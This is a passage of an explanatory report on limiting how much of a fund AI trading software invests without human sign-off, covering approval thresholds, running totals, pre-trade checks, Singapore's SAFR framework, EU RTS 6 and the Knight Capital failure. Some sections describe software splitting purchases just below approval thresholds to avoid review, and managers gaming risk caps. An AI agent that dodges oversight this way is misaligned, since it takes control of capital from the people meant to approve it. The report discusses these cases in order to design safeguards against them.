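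A third measure is the automated part's contribution to the fund's risk of loss. One way to estimate it is to look at the fund's worst days and work out how much of the loss came from the automated part. Another uses the typical yearly swing (the standard deviation) in the value of each part. If A is the swing in the automated part in dollars, B is the swing in the rest, and r is the correlation between them, then:

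> Share by risk = (A² + rAB) ÷ (A² + B² + 2rAB)

The correlation runs from −1, when the two parts always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together. Suppose the software's $100 million typically swings by 20% a year and the other $900 million by 10%, so A is $20 million and B is $90 million. With a correlation of 0.5, the software contributes about 13% of the fund's risk. The share falls to 5% if the correlation is 0 and rises to 18% if it is 1. At −0.5 the share is negative, because the software tends to gain when the rest of the fund loses. A cap on risk would then not restrict the software at its current size, even though nobody approves its trades.

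Borrowing widens the gap between the measures. Suppose the software borrows $400 million on top of its $100 million and invests it all in the same way:

| Measure (illustration) | No borrowing | $400 million borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Capital given to the software ÷ NAV | 10% | 10% |
| Automated positions ÷ NAV | 10% | 50% |
| Automated share of a year's trades | 85% | 97% |
| Automated share of risk, correlation 0.5 | 13% | 54% |

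A manager who reported only the capital given to the software could truthfully say the share was 10% in both cases. A contract should therefore define the share by positions, including those bought with borrowed money. Both sides can check that figure against the fund's records, and the manager can report flow next to it. Risk is harder to use in a contract, because the manager could bring the fund back under its cap by changing the estimated correlation without selling anything.

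### Which approvals take a trade out of the share

Even if approving a strategy doesn't count as approving its trades, the contract has to define which approvals do count. A practical test is whether the approval specifies the investment, whether to buy or sell it, a maximum amount and an expiry date. "Buy up to €2 million of the pump maker by Friday" passes, but "Use this model until June" doesn't, because the person who approved it didn't know that the model would buy the pump maker. In IOSCO's terms, a strategy that trades by itself after the second kind of approval is at best human-on-the-loop, and only if someone is watching it.

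A purchase that a person approves stays out of the automated share, even if an algorithm places the order. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) distinguishes algorithms that decide what to buy or sell from algorithms that execute orders. If a manager approves the €2 million purchase and an execution algorithm splits it into 100 lots, the manager still made the investment decision.

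The purchase is still algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains that trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any part of an order other than where to send it, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader authorises the order. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either. ESMA says professional trading without algorithms is now an exception, so a cap on "algorithmic trading" would cover nearly everything a large fund does. The definition is useful for finding orders that could disrupt a market, but a share cap needs a narrower one.

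Trade reports come closer to what a share cap needs. Under the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, an investment firm must report which person or algorithm decided on a trade for the firm itself or for a client who gave it discretion. If an algorithm decided, the firm reports an identifier unique to that "set of code or trading strategy". The report therefore lists the algorithm as the decision-maker even if a committee approved its code, which supports treating approval of a strategy as separate from approval of its trades.

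A firm could add up the trades under each algorithm's code to estimate its automated share by flow. The estimate would be rough because the report has no separate entry for sign-off. If software proposes the pump-maker purchase and a manager approves it, the firm has to judge which of them made the decision, and another firm might judge differently. To calculate the share properly, a firm would need its own record of approvals. The UK is overhauling these reports from April 2028, but the rules will still distinguish decisions by people from decisions by algorithms. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) describes a new code that trading venues will use when a person made the decision but the venue doesn't have to identify that person.

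Approval of a strategy also becomes out of date, because the model now trading may be quite different from the one a committee approved months earlier. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining it.

### Sixty purchases just below the threshold

Suppose the $1 billion fund requires human approval for any purchase above $2 million. Its software could make 60 purchases of $1.9 million each without approval, committing $114 million, or 11.4% of the fund. These purchases would comply with the threshold but exceed a 10% cap on the share of the fund invested without approval.

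Software could arrive at this pattern without anyone intending to avoid review. If its designers tell it to minimise costs, and waiting for approval makes purchases more expensive, the cheapest order may well be the largest one that doesn't need approval.

Asia Asset Management's *Governed autonomy* (2025) proposes that trading algorithms act alone only within preset limits, such as a maximum position of 2% of the portfolio, and that humans review anything larger. It suggests no limit on the total they may invest without review. The algorithms could therefore fill the whole portfolio with 50 positions of 2% each without human review.

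The article also proposes sending decisions to a person when the software's confidence falls below a threshold. In its example, a credit system is right only 65% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, so the lender sets the threshold at 92% to ensure that 90% of the decisions that pass are correct. This is better than trusting the software's own estimate, but it has the same weakness as a threshold based on size. If 60 purchases pass at 90% reliability, about six will be wrong, and at $1.9 million each they total $11.4 million.

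Some rules for much smaller sums already limit both single transactions and running totals. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) excuses firms from reporting some purchases in employee share plans. Among other conditions, a one-off purchase can be worth at most €1,000, and repeated purchases of the same instrument by one investor can total at most €500 a month. Without the monthly limit, an employee could make 20 purchases of €900 each, and none of the €18,000 would be reported.

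A running total also needs a rule for which orders to count together. The €200 million fund could add up all unapproved orders in one company over 20 trading days, and require sign-off once the total exceeds €1 million. The third of the four €500,000 orders for the pump maker in the earlier example would then need approval. According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, ESMA's briefing similarly implies that firms need cumulative checks so that nobody can get around a limit by splitting an order.

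Grouping by company misses a bet spread across many companies, such as €12 million split equally among the shares of 30 industrial companies. A separate total for each strategy would include the whole bet, but the firm decides what counts as one strategy. ESMA has found that firms can treat many instruments and markets as a single strategy or claim to have thousands of strategies. A firm with a €5 million limit per strategy could comply by dividing one model into ten and counting each as a separate strategy. That would be harder to justify under ESMA's definition of a strategy as a set of decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective.

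US limits on futures positions offer a stricter way to group investments. Willkie's *CFTC Finalizes Position Aggregation Rules* (2016), a law firm's summary of rules from the US derivatives regulator, explains that traders had to combine positions in any account whose trading they controlled or in which they owned at least 10%. They also had to include positions held by anyone they were acting with by agreement. The 2016 rules also required traders to include accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies", in proportion to their stake, however small.

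In 2019 the regulator's staff extended relief that applied the identical-strategies test only to traders who deliberately used several accounts to get around the limits, according to National Law Review. That exception would suit automated investing poorly. Software might split a purchase to reduce costs rather than to evade a limit, but the fund ends up with the same position either way.

### Offsetting positions and outside funds

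Suppose the software in the $1 billion fund buys $300 million of shares it predicts will do well and sells short $300 million of shares it predicts will do badly. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price.) Its net position is zero, so under a cap on net positions, the automated share would be 0%. Its gross position, which counts both sides, is $600 million, or 60% of NAV. If the first group falls by 10% and the second rises by 10%, the fund loses $60 million.

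Counting everything gross overstates the capital at risk. If the software buys 50,000 of the pump maker's shares in the morning and sells them in the afternoon, the fund no longer has a position, so the trades should count only toward flow. A reasonable rule is to net purchases and sales of the same security and count positions in different securities gross. This still overstates the risk of some hedges, such as a currency contract that protects a foreign bond, so the contract that sets the cap could list the hedges that may be netted.

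The firm shouldn't net the software's positions against those a person chose, even in the same company. If a manager has approved a €3 million holding in the pump maker and the software shorts €2 million of the same shares, the fund's net holding is €1 million, but the software has still taken a €2 million position that nobody approved. The firm therefore has to record whether a person or the software chose each part of a holding, and use a consistent rule for which part it sells first.

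Outside funds raise a similar problem. Suppose a person at the $1 billion fund approves a $100 million investment in another fund, and software invests 60% of that fund without sign-off. If her approval covers the whole investment, the investment adds nothing to the automated share. If the firm looks through to how the outside fund invests its money, the investment adds $60 million, or 6% of NAV.

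Looking through fits the cap's purpose better, since otherwise a manager could avoid the cap by moving the software into a separate fund. But it requires information that the outside manager may not provide. If that information is missing, the contract could count the whole $100 million as automated, which would give managers a reason to ask for it.

ESMA states that an investment firm using a third party's algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with the rules on algorithmic trading. That principle concerns legal responsibility, but it makes sense to apply it to the capped share too. If a supplier's software chooses the pump maker and nobody at the firm approves the purchase, the full amount counts toward the share.

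### From a tolerable loss to a cap

A fund could choose 10% because it is a round number, but it could also work backwards from the loss it is willing to accept:

> Share cap = loss the fund can tolerate ÷ loss on the automated part before someone stops it

If the fund can tolerate losing 2% of its value and the automated part could lose 25% before anyone stops it, the cap is 2 ÷ 25, or 8% of the fund. The $1 billion fund could let software invest up to $80 million. The €200 million fund's cap would be €16 million, so the €20 million in the earlier examples would be too high. These percentages are illustrative, and the cap depends mostly on the 25%, which the fund has to estimate.

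That estimate depends partly on how quickly people react. Suppose the software can lose 5% a day in a bad market, and the firm needs three days to notice the problem and two to sell. Ignoring compounding, the automated share loses 25%. If the firm could notice within a day, the loss would be 15%, and the same tolerance would allow a cap of about 13%. Better monitoring can therefore justify a larger automated share. But prices can fall overnight, before anyone can sell, and a stress test based on the past decade may leave out the event that causes the loss. If the automated share actually lost 40%, an 8% cap would allow a loss of 3.2% of total capital.

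If software borrows to invest five times its capital, a 25% fall in its positions costs 125% of that capital, so the 8% cap must apply to the value of its positions. The $1 billion fund could then hold $80 million of automated positions, which would need only $16 million of the fund's own capital at that level of borrowing.

The most doubtful assumption is that the rest of the fund loses nothing at the same time. If the 2% is a limit on the whole fund's loss, the formula becomes:

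> Share cap = (T − m) ÷ (L − m)

Here T is the tolerable loss, L is the loss on the automated part, and m is the loss on the rest of the fund at the same time. With T at 2% and L at 25%, the cap is 8% if the rest of the fund is unchanged. If the rest loses 1%, the cap falls to about 4%. If it loses 2%, the cap is zero, because the human-approved investments have already lost as much as the fund can tolerate.

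A fund that owns mostly shares can easily lose more than 2% without any automation, so it may want to limit only the extra loss that automation causes. Suppose the market falls and the human-approved investments lose 10% while the automated part loses 25%. Automation then accounts for the extra 15 percentage points, assuming that people would otherwise have invested that money like the rest, and the cap would be 2 ÷ 15, or about 13%. Correlation between the two parts' losses lowers the cap if the 2% refers to the fund's total loss but raises it if the 2% refers to the extra loss, so the fund has to specify which it means.

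Even with the second definition, the software can damage the rest of the fund. If the software's portfolio and the rest of the fund both own shares in the pump maker, heavy selling by the software lowers the price of the shares that a person approved. If this costs the rest of the fund 0.5% of its value, entering that loss as m in the formula lowers the cap from 8% to about 6%. A correlation estimated in calm markets could miss this effect, because it appears when the software sells quickly.

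A fund must also decide how often it can tolerate the loss. If it restores the software's money to 8% of NAV after each failure, three failures in a year would cost nearly 6%. The fund could instead reduce the software's budget after a loss and let only a committee restore it. Price movements can also push the share above its cap without any new trades, which the people monitoring the share have to deal with.

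### Why a spending limit can beat full freedom and full review

Companies faced a similar problem long before they had investment software. A division manager usually knows more about her projects than headquarters does, but she may want to spend too much. Headquarters can let her spend freely, investigate every project, or give her a budget and investigate only the requests that exceed it.

Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process*, explain corporate budgets as a response to this combination of private information and conflicting incentives. In their model, headquarters gives a division an initial spending limit, and the division's manager can ask for more at the risk of an audit. Under this arrangement, firms can invest too little when capital is highly productive and too much when it isn't. In *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998), they find that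 headquarters should delegate more when investigations cost more. This result depends on the two levels of management having similar but not identical preferences.

A cost comparison shows why the arrangement can work. Suppose software places 1,000 orders of €100,000 and 50 orders of €4 million in a year. Reviewing an order costs €500 in staff time, and errors cost an average of 0.1% of the value of an unreviewed order. The example assumes that reviewers catch every error, which overstates their accuracy.

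| Approach (illustration) | Cost of review | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | €0 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Review everything | €525,000 | €0 | €525,000 |
| Review orders above €1 million | €25,000 | €100,000 | €125,000 |

The threshold is the better option because reviewing a €100,000 order costs five times as much as the error it prevents, while reviewing a €4 million order saves eight times what the review costs. The threshold would still be better if reviewers caught only half the errors.

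*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents this trade-off as a formula for AI agents. The expected cost per action is:

> T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that run without review, c is the cost of reviewing an action, and h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action. β measures how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When h is less than c, the share that minimizes the total cost of review and harm is a = (c − h) / (2βh), provided this value is between 0 and 1.

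For a low-stakes agent whose harm is about a third of the review cost, the book gives 0.78 as the best share of actions to leave unreviewed, so people would review about a fifth. If harm rises to 0.8 of the review cost, the best share falls to 0.08, and if harm exceeds the review cost, people should review everything. The first two results fit a β of 1.5, with harm in the low-stakes case at 0.3 of the review cost. With the same β, harm at a tenth of the review cost gives an answer of 3, which means full autonomy is cheapest and the formula recommends no review. Because the formula counts actions rather than money, a fund would have to apply it separately to orders of different sizes to use it for limiting capital.

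A limit can help even when nobody reviews requests above it. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study a decision-maker who can't pay a better-informed but biased agent to behave differently and can only restrict the agent's choices. They find conditions under which the best restriction is an interval, such as any amount up to a ceiling, and show that these conditions hold when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

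For example, suppose the right amount to invest is equally likely to be anything from zero to €4 million. A trader knows the right amount but always wants to invest €1 million more, while her boss knows only the range. If the boss lets her choose freely, the average squared error is 1, with amounts in millions of euros. If he makes her invest €2 million every time, it is 1.33. If he lets her choose any amount up to €3 million, it falls to 0.67. The ceiling limits her overspending, and below it the fund still benefits from what she knows.

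The result depends on how biased she is. If she wanted to invest €2 million too much, the best ceiling would be €2 million and she would choose that amount every time, so her knowledge would be worth nothing to the fund. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) considers repeated decisions and similarly finds that a threshold is best when the agent's bias is small.

*Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) describes the arrangement closest to the fund that combines a share cap with an approval threshold. Headquarters gives a division manager a spending account and refills it over time. The manager pays for small projects from the account without asking, and sends large ones to headquarters, which audits them and pays for them separately. If an audit shows that she exaggerated a project's merits, headquarters punishes her.

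The account discourages waste because every euro the manager spends today leaves her with less for later projects. An audited project doesn't need that discipline, so it leaves her account unchanged. Likewise, the €200 million fund doesn't count the approved €2 million pump-maker purchase toward its €20 million share cap. Malenko also finds that a large enough project should go to headquarters for an audit even if the manager could pay for it from her account, which supports using an approval threshold as well as a cap.

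In an extension with several kinds of audit, larger projects receive more effective and more expensive audits. An asset manager does something similar when it sends a €2 million order to a portfolio manager and a €4 million order to the head of investments.

### Where software differs from a division manager

The manager in Malenko's model likes to spend and to run a larger business. Ordinary investment software has no such preference, and if it regularly invested €1 million too much, its owner could correct the program, whereas a human trader might respond to the same correction by exaggerating her next proposal. The case for limiting software rests more on mistakes nobody has found yet, such as the double-counted sales, than on a known preference for spending.

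People who build or sell the software may still want it to manage more capital. Empire-building theory applies fairly well to a team whose bonus depends on the amount its model manages, because that team has a reason to exaggerate what the model can do. Someone outside the team should set its budget.

The spending account also works less well with a program that doesn't consider future opportunities. A manager with €5 million left may reject a mediocre project because she expects a better one next month, but software that considers only today's ranking will spend it today. The fund could use up its share cap on the first acceptable purchases of the year and have no room for the best ones. The cap alone doesn't prevent this, but designers can correct it by penalizing the program for using the budget, so that a purchase has to earn more as the remaining amount shrinks.

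Malenko assumes that the quality of each project is independent of the others. But orders from one AI model share its data, code and assumptions, so 60 purchases may all contain the same mistake. The total therefore matters more than it would for 60 unrelated projects. Reviewing a few small orders at random is also worthwhile, because one faulty purchase can reveal the fault behind the other 59. A rule that sends only large orders to a person would leave out these reviews.

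In another extension, headquarters can observe how projects turn out and refills the account based on the manager's performance. A fund could similarly raise its cap after good results. But a rising market can make a poor model look good, and raising the cap then gives the model the most money just before the market turns. Evidence that the model avoids errors and stays within its limits would be a better reason to raise the cap.

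The reviewer may also have an incentive to approve orders without checking them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. She delegates without checking if checking isn't worth the effort and delegating is still better than doing the task herself. A portfolio manager who makes the same choice may click "approve" on every order above the threshold. The fund's records would then exclude those orders from the automated share, even though she gave them no more thought than the orders below the threshold.

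A threshold also changes which software a fund should choose. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, show that the best algorithm for working alone can perform much worse in a team with people than one designed for the cases they will delegate to it. A model excellent at valuing large, unusual investments but mediocre at routine ones might have the best overall record. If people approve every large investment themselves, the fund should choose its software by testing it on the small orders it will place alone.

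## Checks before an automated order goes out

A share cap or an approval threshold works only if the fund applies it before an order reaches the market. As in the earlier examples, the €200 million fund has a share cap of €20 million, an approval threshold of €1 million per order and a pre-trade limit of €5 million per order. Suppose it has already invested €19.4 million without sign-off when its software proposes buying €2 million of the pump maker's shares.

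The fund's order system first confirms that the firm has registered this program and allows it to buy shares for this fund. It then checks size and exposure. The order is below €5 million and would raise the fund's holding to 1.5% of NAV, within the 2% maximum for any one company. A computer can do all this in a fraction of a second because none of it needs judgement.

The system then finds that the order exceeds both the €600,000 left under the share cap and the €1 million threshold for sign-off, so it holds the order and sends it to the portfolio manager. She can approve it, refuse it or reduce the amount. The system records the proposal, the limits it applied and her decision.

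The table follows this order and four later ones, assuming that she hasn't yet answered any request:

| Proposed order | What the system does | Invested without sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million of the pump maker | Holds it for sign-off, because it is above the threshold | €19.4 million |
| €400,000 of a bank | Sends it | €19.8 million |
| €400,000 of an airline | Holds it for sign-off, because only €200,000 remains under the cap | €19.8 million |
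| €20 million of the pump maker, after a data error | Blocks it | €19.8 million |
| €50,000 of a retailer, from an unregistered program | Blocks it | €19.8 million |

The running total has to include orders that the system has sent but the market hasn't yet filled. Suppose the fund has €600,000 of room left under its cap, and two programs each propose a €400,000 purchase at the same moment. Each order passes the check on its own, so both go out and the fund ends up at €20.2 million, €200,000 over the cap. The system can avoid this by reserving room under the cap when it sends an order and freeing that room if the order fails.

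### Singapore's SAFR framework

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of companies published a detailed design for such checks on 3 July 2026 in the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists eight companies that helped develop it, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa.

SAFR is an industry proposal that firms don't have to follow. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that it isn't regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and doesn't indicate what future guidance will require. MAS's separate guidelines on AI risk do set expectations, but take effect in stages from October 2027. MAS was still finalising them in August 2026, when it told parliament that they would cover agents.

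Before an agent acts, it must declare what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. This declaration goes into a single record, the "governance envelope", which four components then use. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes each component.

The agent identity component first checks the agent against its entry in a register. The controls repository holds the firm's rules, which can include company policies, regulations, product rules and client mandates. A pension scheme's 10% share cap would belong there. The disposition engine checks the proposed action against the relevant rules and determines what happens to it. An audit log records every decision in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

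The disposition engine either denies the action, escalates it to a person, executes it automatically, or "observes" it, which means the action goes ahead but the system flags it for monitoring. If the fund used SAFR, the engine would escalate the €2 million order and deny the €20 million one.

A person can sign off on an order only if it is escalated. When a purchase is observed, the fund commits the money before anyone looks at the flag, so the purchase counts toward the automated share, as an automatic one does. A firm could put every order through SAFR and still have an automated share of 100% if it observed all of them.

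A firm can install the checks in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. With native integration, the agent produces the record before each action. With a gateway, a separate program intercepts the agent's outgoing requests. The gateway seems safer for enforcing a limit on capital, because a faulty agent might fail to produce a record but would still have to send its order through the gateway, provided it has no other route to the market. Native integration may give reviewers a better account of the agent's reasons, since a gateway might receive little more than the order.

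SAFR's design covers trading orders, but the reported trials involved payments and treasury operations, wealth management document reviews, and drafts of client material. A payment agent can check an invoice against a purchase order, but no document can confirm that the pump maker's shares are worth buying. The trials are therefore better evidence that firms can build these checks than that the checks will stop bad investments.

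SAFR also doesn't aim to have a person approve every action. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* explains that the framework assumes agents act too quickly and too often for manual intervention to be practical. Each firm decides which actions to escalate, and SAFR does not appear to suggest a threshold or a cap.

A client may not know what limits the firm has set. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that outsiders can't inspect the limits that a firm's internal controls enforce. It proposes a published profile of what an agent may do and how well the firm has tested those permissions. The pension scheme could compare this profile with its contract, but it would still have to trust that the firm's system enforced the limits in the profile.

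### Limits that US and EU law already require

Automatic checks on orders are much older than AI agents, and the main ones are compulsory. In the United States, the SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one.

Under this rule, a broker must reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must keep these financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a fund can't switch them off. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

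The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds but gives no figures. Brokers set them largely to protect themselves and the market, so they may have little to do with the fund's mandate. If the broker for the €200 million fund set a threshold of €50 million, the software could invest more than twice the €20 million share cap without the broker rejecting anything, so the fund has to apply the cap in its own system.

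Firms also change their thresholds during the day. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists common failings. Some firms set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business or couldn't show why they had chosen them. Others had inadequate procedures for approving temporary changes and restoring the old thresholds afterwards. If a manager raises a limit for one busy afternoon and forgets to lower it, software could use the higher limit for months.

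In the EU, MiFID II requires controls on algorithmic trading, which it defines as involving "limited or no human intervention". Under ESMA's 2026 briefing, a trader's approval doesn't stop an order from counting as algorithmic trading, so the pump-maker order must still pass the automatic checks after the manager approves it.

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to block orders with abnormal prices, values or volumes, and to limit how many messages their systems send to an exchange. Orders count toward these limits as soon as the firm sends them. The system must also disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If the €200 million fund's execution algorithm had such a limit at 150 lots, a fault that made it keep buying after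 the planned 100 would make the fund buy at most 50 extra lots.

Before using a trading algorithm, the firm must also set limits on the number of investments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the number of trading venues and "the strategy positions". The limit on positions is fairly close to a share cap, because it restricts how much a strategy can hold. But the firm chooses the limit, and the article doesn't stop it from choosing one as large as the whole fund. The limit also applies whether or not a person approved the positions.

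RTS 6 applies mainly to investment firms. A fund manager that sends its orders through a broker may not have to follow it directly, but ESMA considers a firm that executes another firm's algorithmic orders responsible for complying. The fund manager's orders should therefore pass through at least one set of checks.

ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order that fails a check, from soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower level. Traders can override a soft block, preferably only after a deliberate step such as retyping the order. They shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by changing its settings or splitting the order into smaller ones. The briefing is not binding, but RTS 6 itself allows exceptions to the pre-trade controls only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management must verify the exception, and a designated person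 must authorise it.

RTS 6 also requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must know which algorithm or trader is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders without stopping everything else. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must both monitor it while it trades, and their system must alert them within five seconds of an unexpected event.

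Compliance staff must at all times be able to use the kill function or reach someone who can. If the algorithm comes from a supplier, ESMA wants the firm to be able to suspend it without asking the supplier. These powers apply only to unfilled orders, so someone still has to decide what to do with any shares the fund has already bought.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault on 1 August 2012. The market access rule was already in force, but Knight's controls didn't meet it, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

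The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders and sent the parts to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on.

When orders with this setting reached the eighth server, the old function began to trade. It should have stopped once it had bought or sold the number of shares the customer wanted. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and hadn't retested the old function. The server therefore kept trading for customers whose orders it had already filled.

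While processing 212 small customer orders, the router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Within 45 minutes Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short sales of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning it, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the system that sent orders, so trading continued. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or send automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for staff to follow in such an incident, and the router stayed connected to the market while they looked for the fault.

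Knight's positions added up to $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit within the first second, and an automatic block at the limit would have stopped the trading then. Even if an employee had seen the problem and stopped the router after one minute, Knight would still have had about $150 million of positions it didn't want.

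Sign-off on the original 212 orders wouldn't have helped, because they were real customer orders. Knight had checks earlier in its system, but the fault arose after them. A firm therefore needs a final check on outgoing orders, including a comparison with what it meant to send.

A limit on the size of each order might not have helped much either, since the trades averaged only about 100 shares. Knight needed a limit on the total value or number of its trades. The share cap also adds up small orders, but a fund may update the total too slowly to stop a fault like Knight's.

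Most funds trade far more slowly than Knight's router did. If the €200 million fund prepares 80 orders overnight and sends them after the market opens, a person has time to stop them. But once the execution algorithm starts trading 50,000 shares in small lots, the fund needs an automatic limit too.

### When nobody answers in time

Suppose the order system sends the €2 million pump-maker order to the portfolio manager at 10:00, and she is on a flight until the evening. SAFR does not appear to specify how long the system should wait or what it should do if she doesn't answer.

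In two other designs for AI agents, work stays on hold until a person responds. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an escalated action stays suspended until the approver explicitly accepts or rejects it. The software company Zafin describes a similar arrangement for its own product in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026). When one of its agents needs an answer, the task stays in an "awaiting-human" state until the answer arrives.

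Holding an order until the manager approves it leaves the decision with a person, but the order can't wait indefinitely because the share price changes. If the pump maker's shares rise from €40 to €46 during her flight, the 50,000 shares will cost €2.3 million instead of €2 million. The reason for buying them may also have disappeared by the time she lands, so she may approve a purchase that the software would no longer propose.

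The request should therefore expire. The fund could give the manager until 11:00 and set a maximum price of €41. If she doesn't answer by then, the system cancels the order and records that the request expired. The software can propose the purchase again after recalculating, but the new request has to go through every check. The system also has to count repeated proposals for the same company together, so that the software can't split the purchase into four orders of €500,000 that need no approval.

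A fund that doesn't want to miss the purchase can name a deputy with the same authority as the manager. If the manager hasn't answered by 10:30, the system sends the request to the deputy, who must be a person for the decision to count as human approval. The Five-Plane design also allows an agent with greater authority to answer an escalated request. A second agent might catch the first one's mistakes, but the purchase would still count as capital invested without human approval.

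The fund could instead let the order go ahead at 11:00 if nobody objects, but the system would then be human-on-the-loop. Buying the shares by default would breach a mandate that requires sign-off.

Cancelling is less obviously the right default for a sale. If the pump maker announces that its accounts were false, every hour of waiting could cost the fund money. The fund could authorise the software in advance to sell up to, say, half of a holding when specific bad news appears and nobody answers the approval request within 15 minutes. But many funds with similar rules could sell at the same time, as China's regulators fear. A fund also needs to cancel related orders together, so that an expired request doesn't leave it with only half of a paired trade.

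### What a real review requires

A person can approve a held order without really reviewing it. A real review requires a reviewer with the authority to decide, adequate information and enough time to respond.

A decision right means that the reviewer can stop an order and keep it stopped. She should be able to refuse or reduce it without permission from the person who built the model. If the head of the software team can reverse her refusal with a phone call, she is only an adviser. RTS 6 similarly requires that risk and compliance staff in algorithmic trading have enough authority to challenge the people responsible for the trading when it becomes disorderly.

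The manager needs information about both the investment and the fund. For the pump-maker order, this means the size, the price, the fund's existing holding, the reason for the purchase and why the order came to her. If the order is merely large, she may need to check whether the fund could resell the shares. She should consider whether the software should be investing any more at all if the order exceeded the share cap.

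Some of this information should come from outside the software. In the earlier example, a data feed counted some of the pump maker's sales twice. A SAFR record might then list rising sales as the reason for the purchase and show the same incorrect figures as evidence. The manager could read the record carefully, find it convincing and approve the purchase. She could catch the error by comparing the figures with the company's published accounts.

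The reviewer needs enough time to use this information. If checking the accounts takes ten minutes and the order expires in two, she can only approve or refuse it on instinct. Some trades may not be able to wait ten minutes. The firm should rely on automatic limits for those trades and count them as automated, instead of collecting approvals that mean very little.

The reviewer's response should also require some thought. The fund could borrow from ESMA's advice on soft blocks and ask the reviewer to type the amount or give a reason for approving it, instead of clicking an already highlighted button. This adds a few seconds to each case and makes it harder to approve 80 orders with one click, though it won't make a careless reviewer careful.

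Later audits depend on records of each order, so the system should keep what the reviewer saw, when the request arrived, when she opened it, what she decided and which version of the limits applied. It should also keep refused, blocked and expired orders. If it kept only completed purchases, auditors wouldn't see that a model was proposing a €20 million mistake every week and the pre-trade limit was blocking it. A complete record can show whether the reviewer had the chance to understand an order, though not whether she did.

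### How many orders two people can review

A larger asset manager's software proposes 400 orders a day. The firm has two reviewers, each with six hours a day for this work, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Together they have 720 minutes:

> 720 minutes ÷ 10 minutes per order = 72 orders a day
>
> 72 ÷ 400 = 18%

The other 328 orders have to wait, be cancelled or go out without review. The firm would need 12 people to review all 400 properly. If it kept two reviewers and made them look at every order, they would have less than two minutes for each.

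The 72 orders could still include most of the money. If the firm sends the 72 largest to its reviewers, and these average €2 million while the rest average €100,000, people review €144 million out of about €177 million, or 81%. The other 82% of orders, with 19% of the money, would go out without sign-off.

Reviewers can also fall behind if the 72 orders don't arrive steadily. If they all arrive at 9:00, the reviewers will reach the last ones at 15:00. If each request expires after an hour, they can review only 12, and the system cancels the other 60. Proposing the orders in smaller groups through the day would help, but orders that depend on each other may have to stay together.

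The workload is also likely to be heaviest when mistakes are most expensive. Suppose prices fall sharply and the software proposes 800 orders, of which 144 are above the approval threshold. The reviewers can check only half of those 144. A manager under pressure might raise the threshold for the day or tell the reviewers to spend only five minutes on each order. Either change would reduce human control in the kind of market where the firm wanted it, so the firm should decide beforehand what happens when the reviewers fall behind. The safest choice for purchases is probably to invest less that day.

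The firm should decide which orders need a person's approval before checking whether it has enough reviewers. If 100 orders a day need review and the reviewers can handle only 72, the firm should hire another reviewer or let the software trade less. Raising the approval threshold to clear the queue would leave 28 orders a day without the review the firm thought they needed.

Zafin's case study also notes that reviewing every item becomes impractical as the number grows. Its alternative is to replay completed work on a schedule to check whether the agents handled it properly. An investment fund could catch a fault this way before it affected the next month's orders, but it would already own whatever the software had bought.

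### How common approval is in retail trading agents

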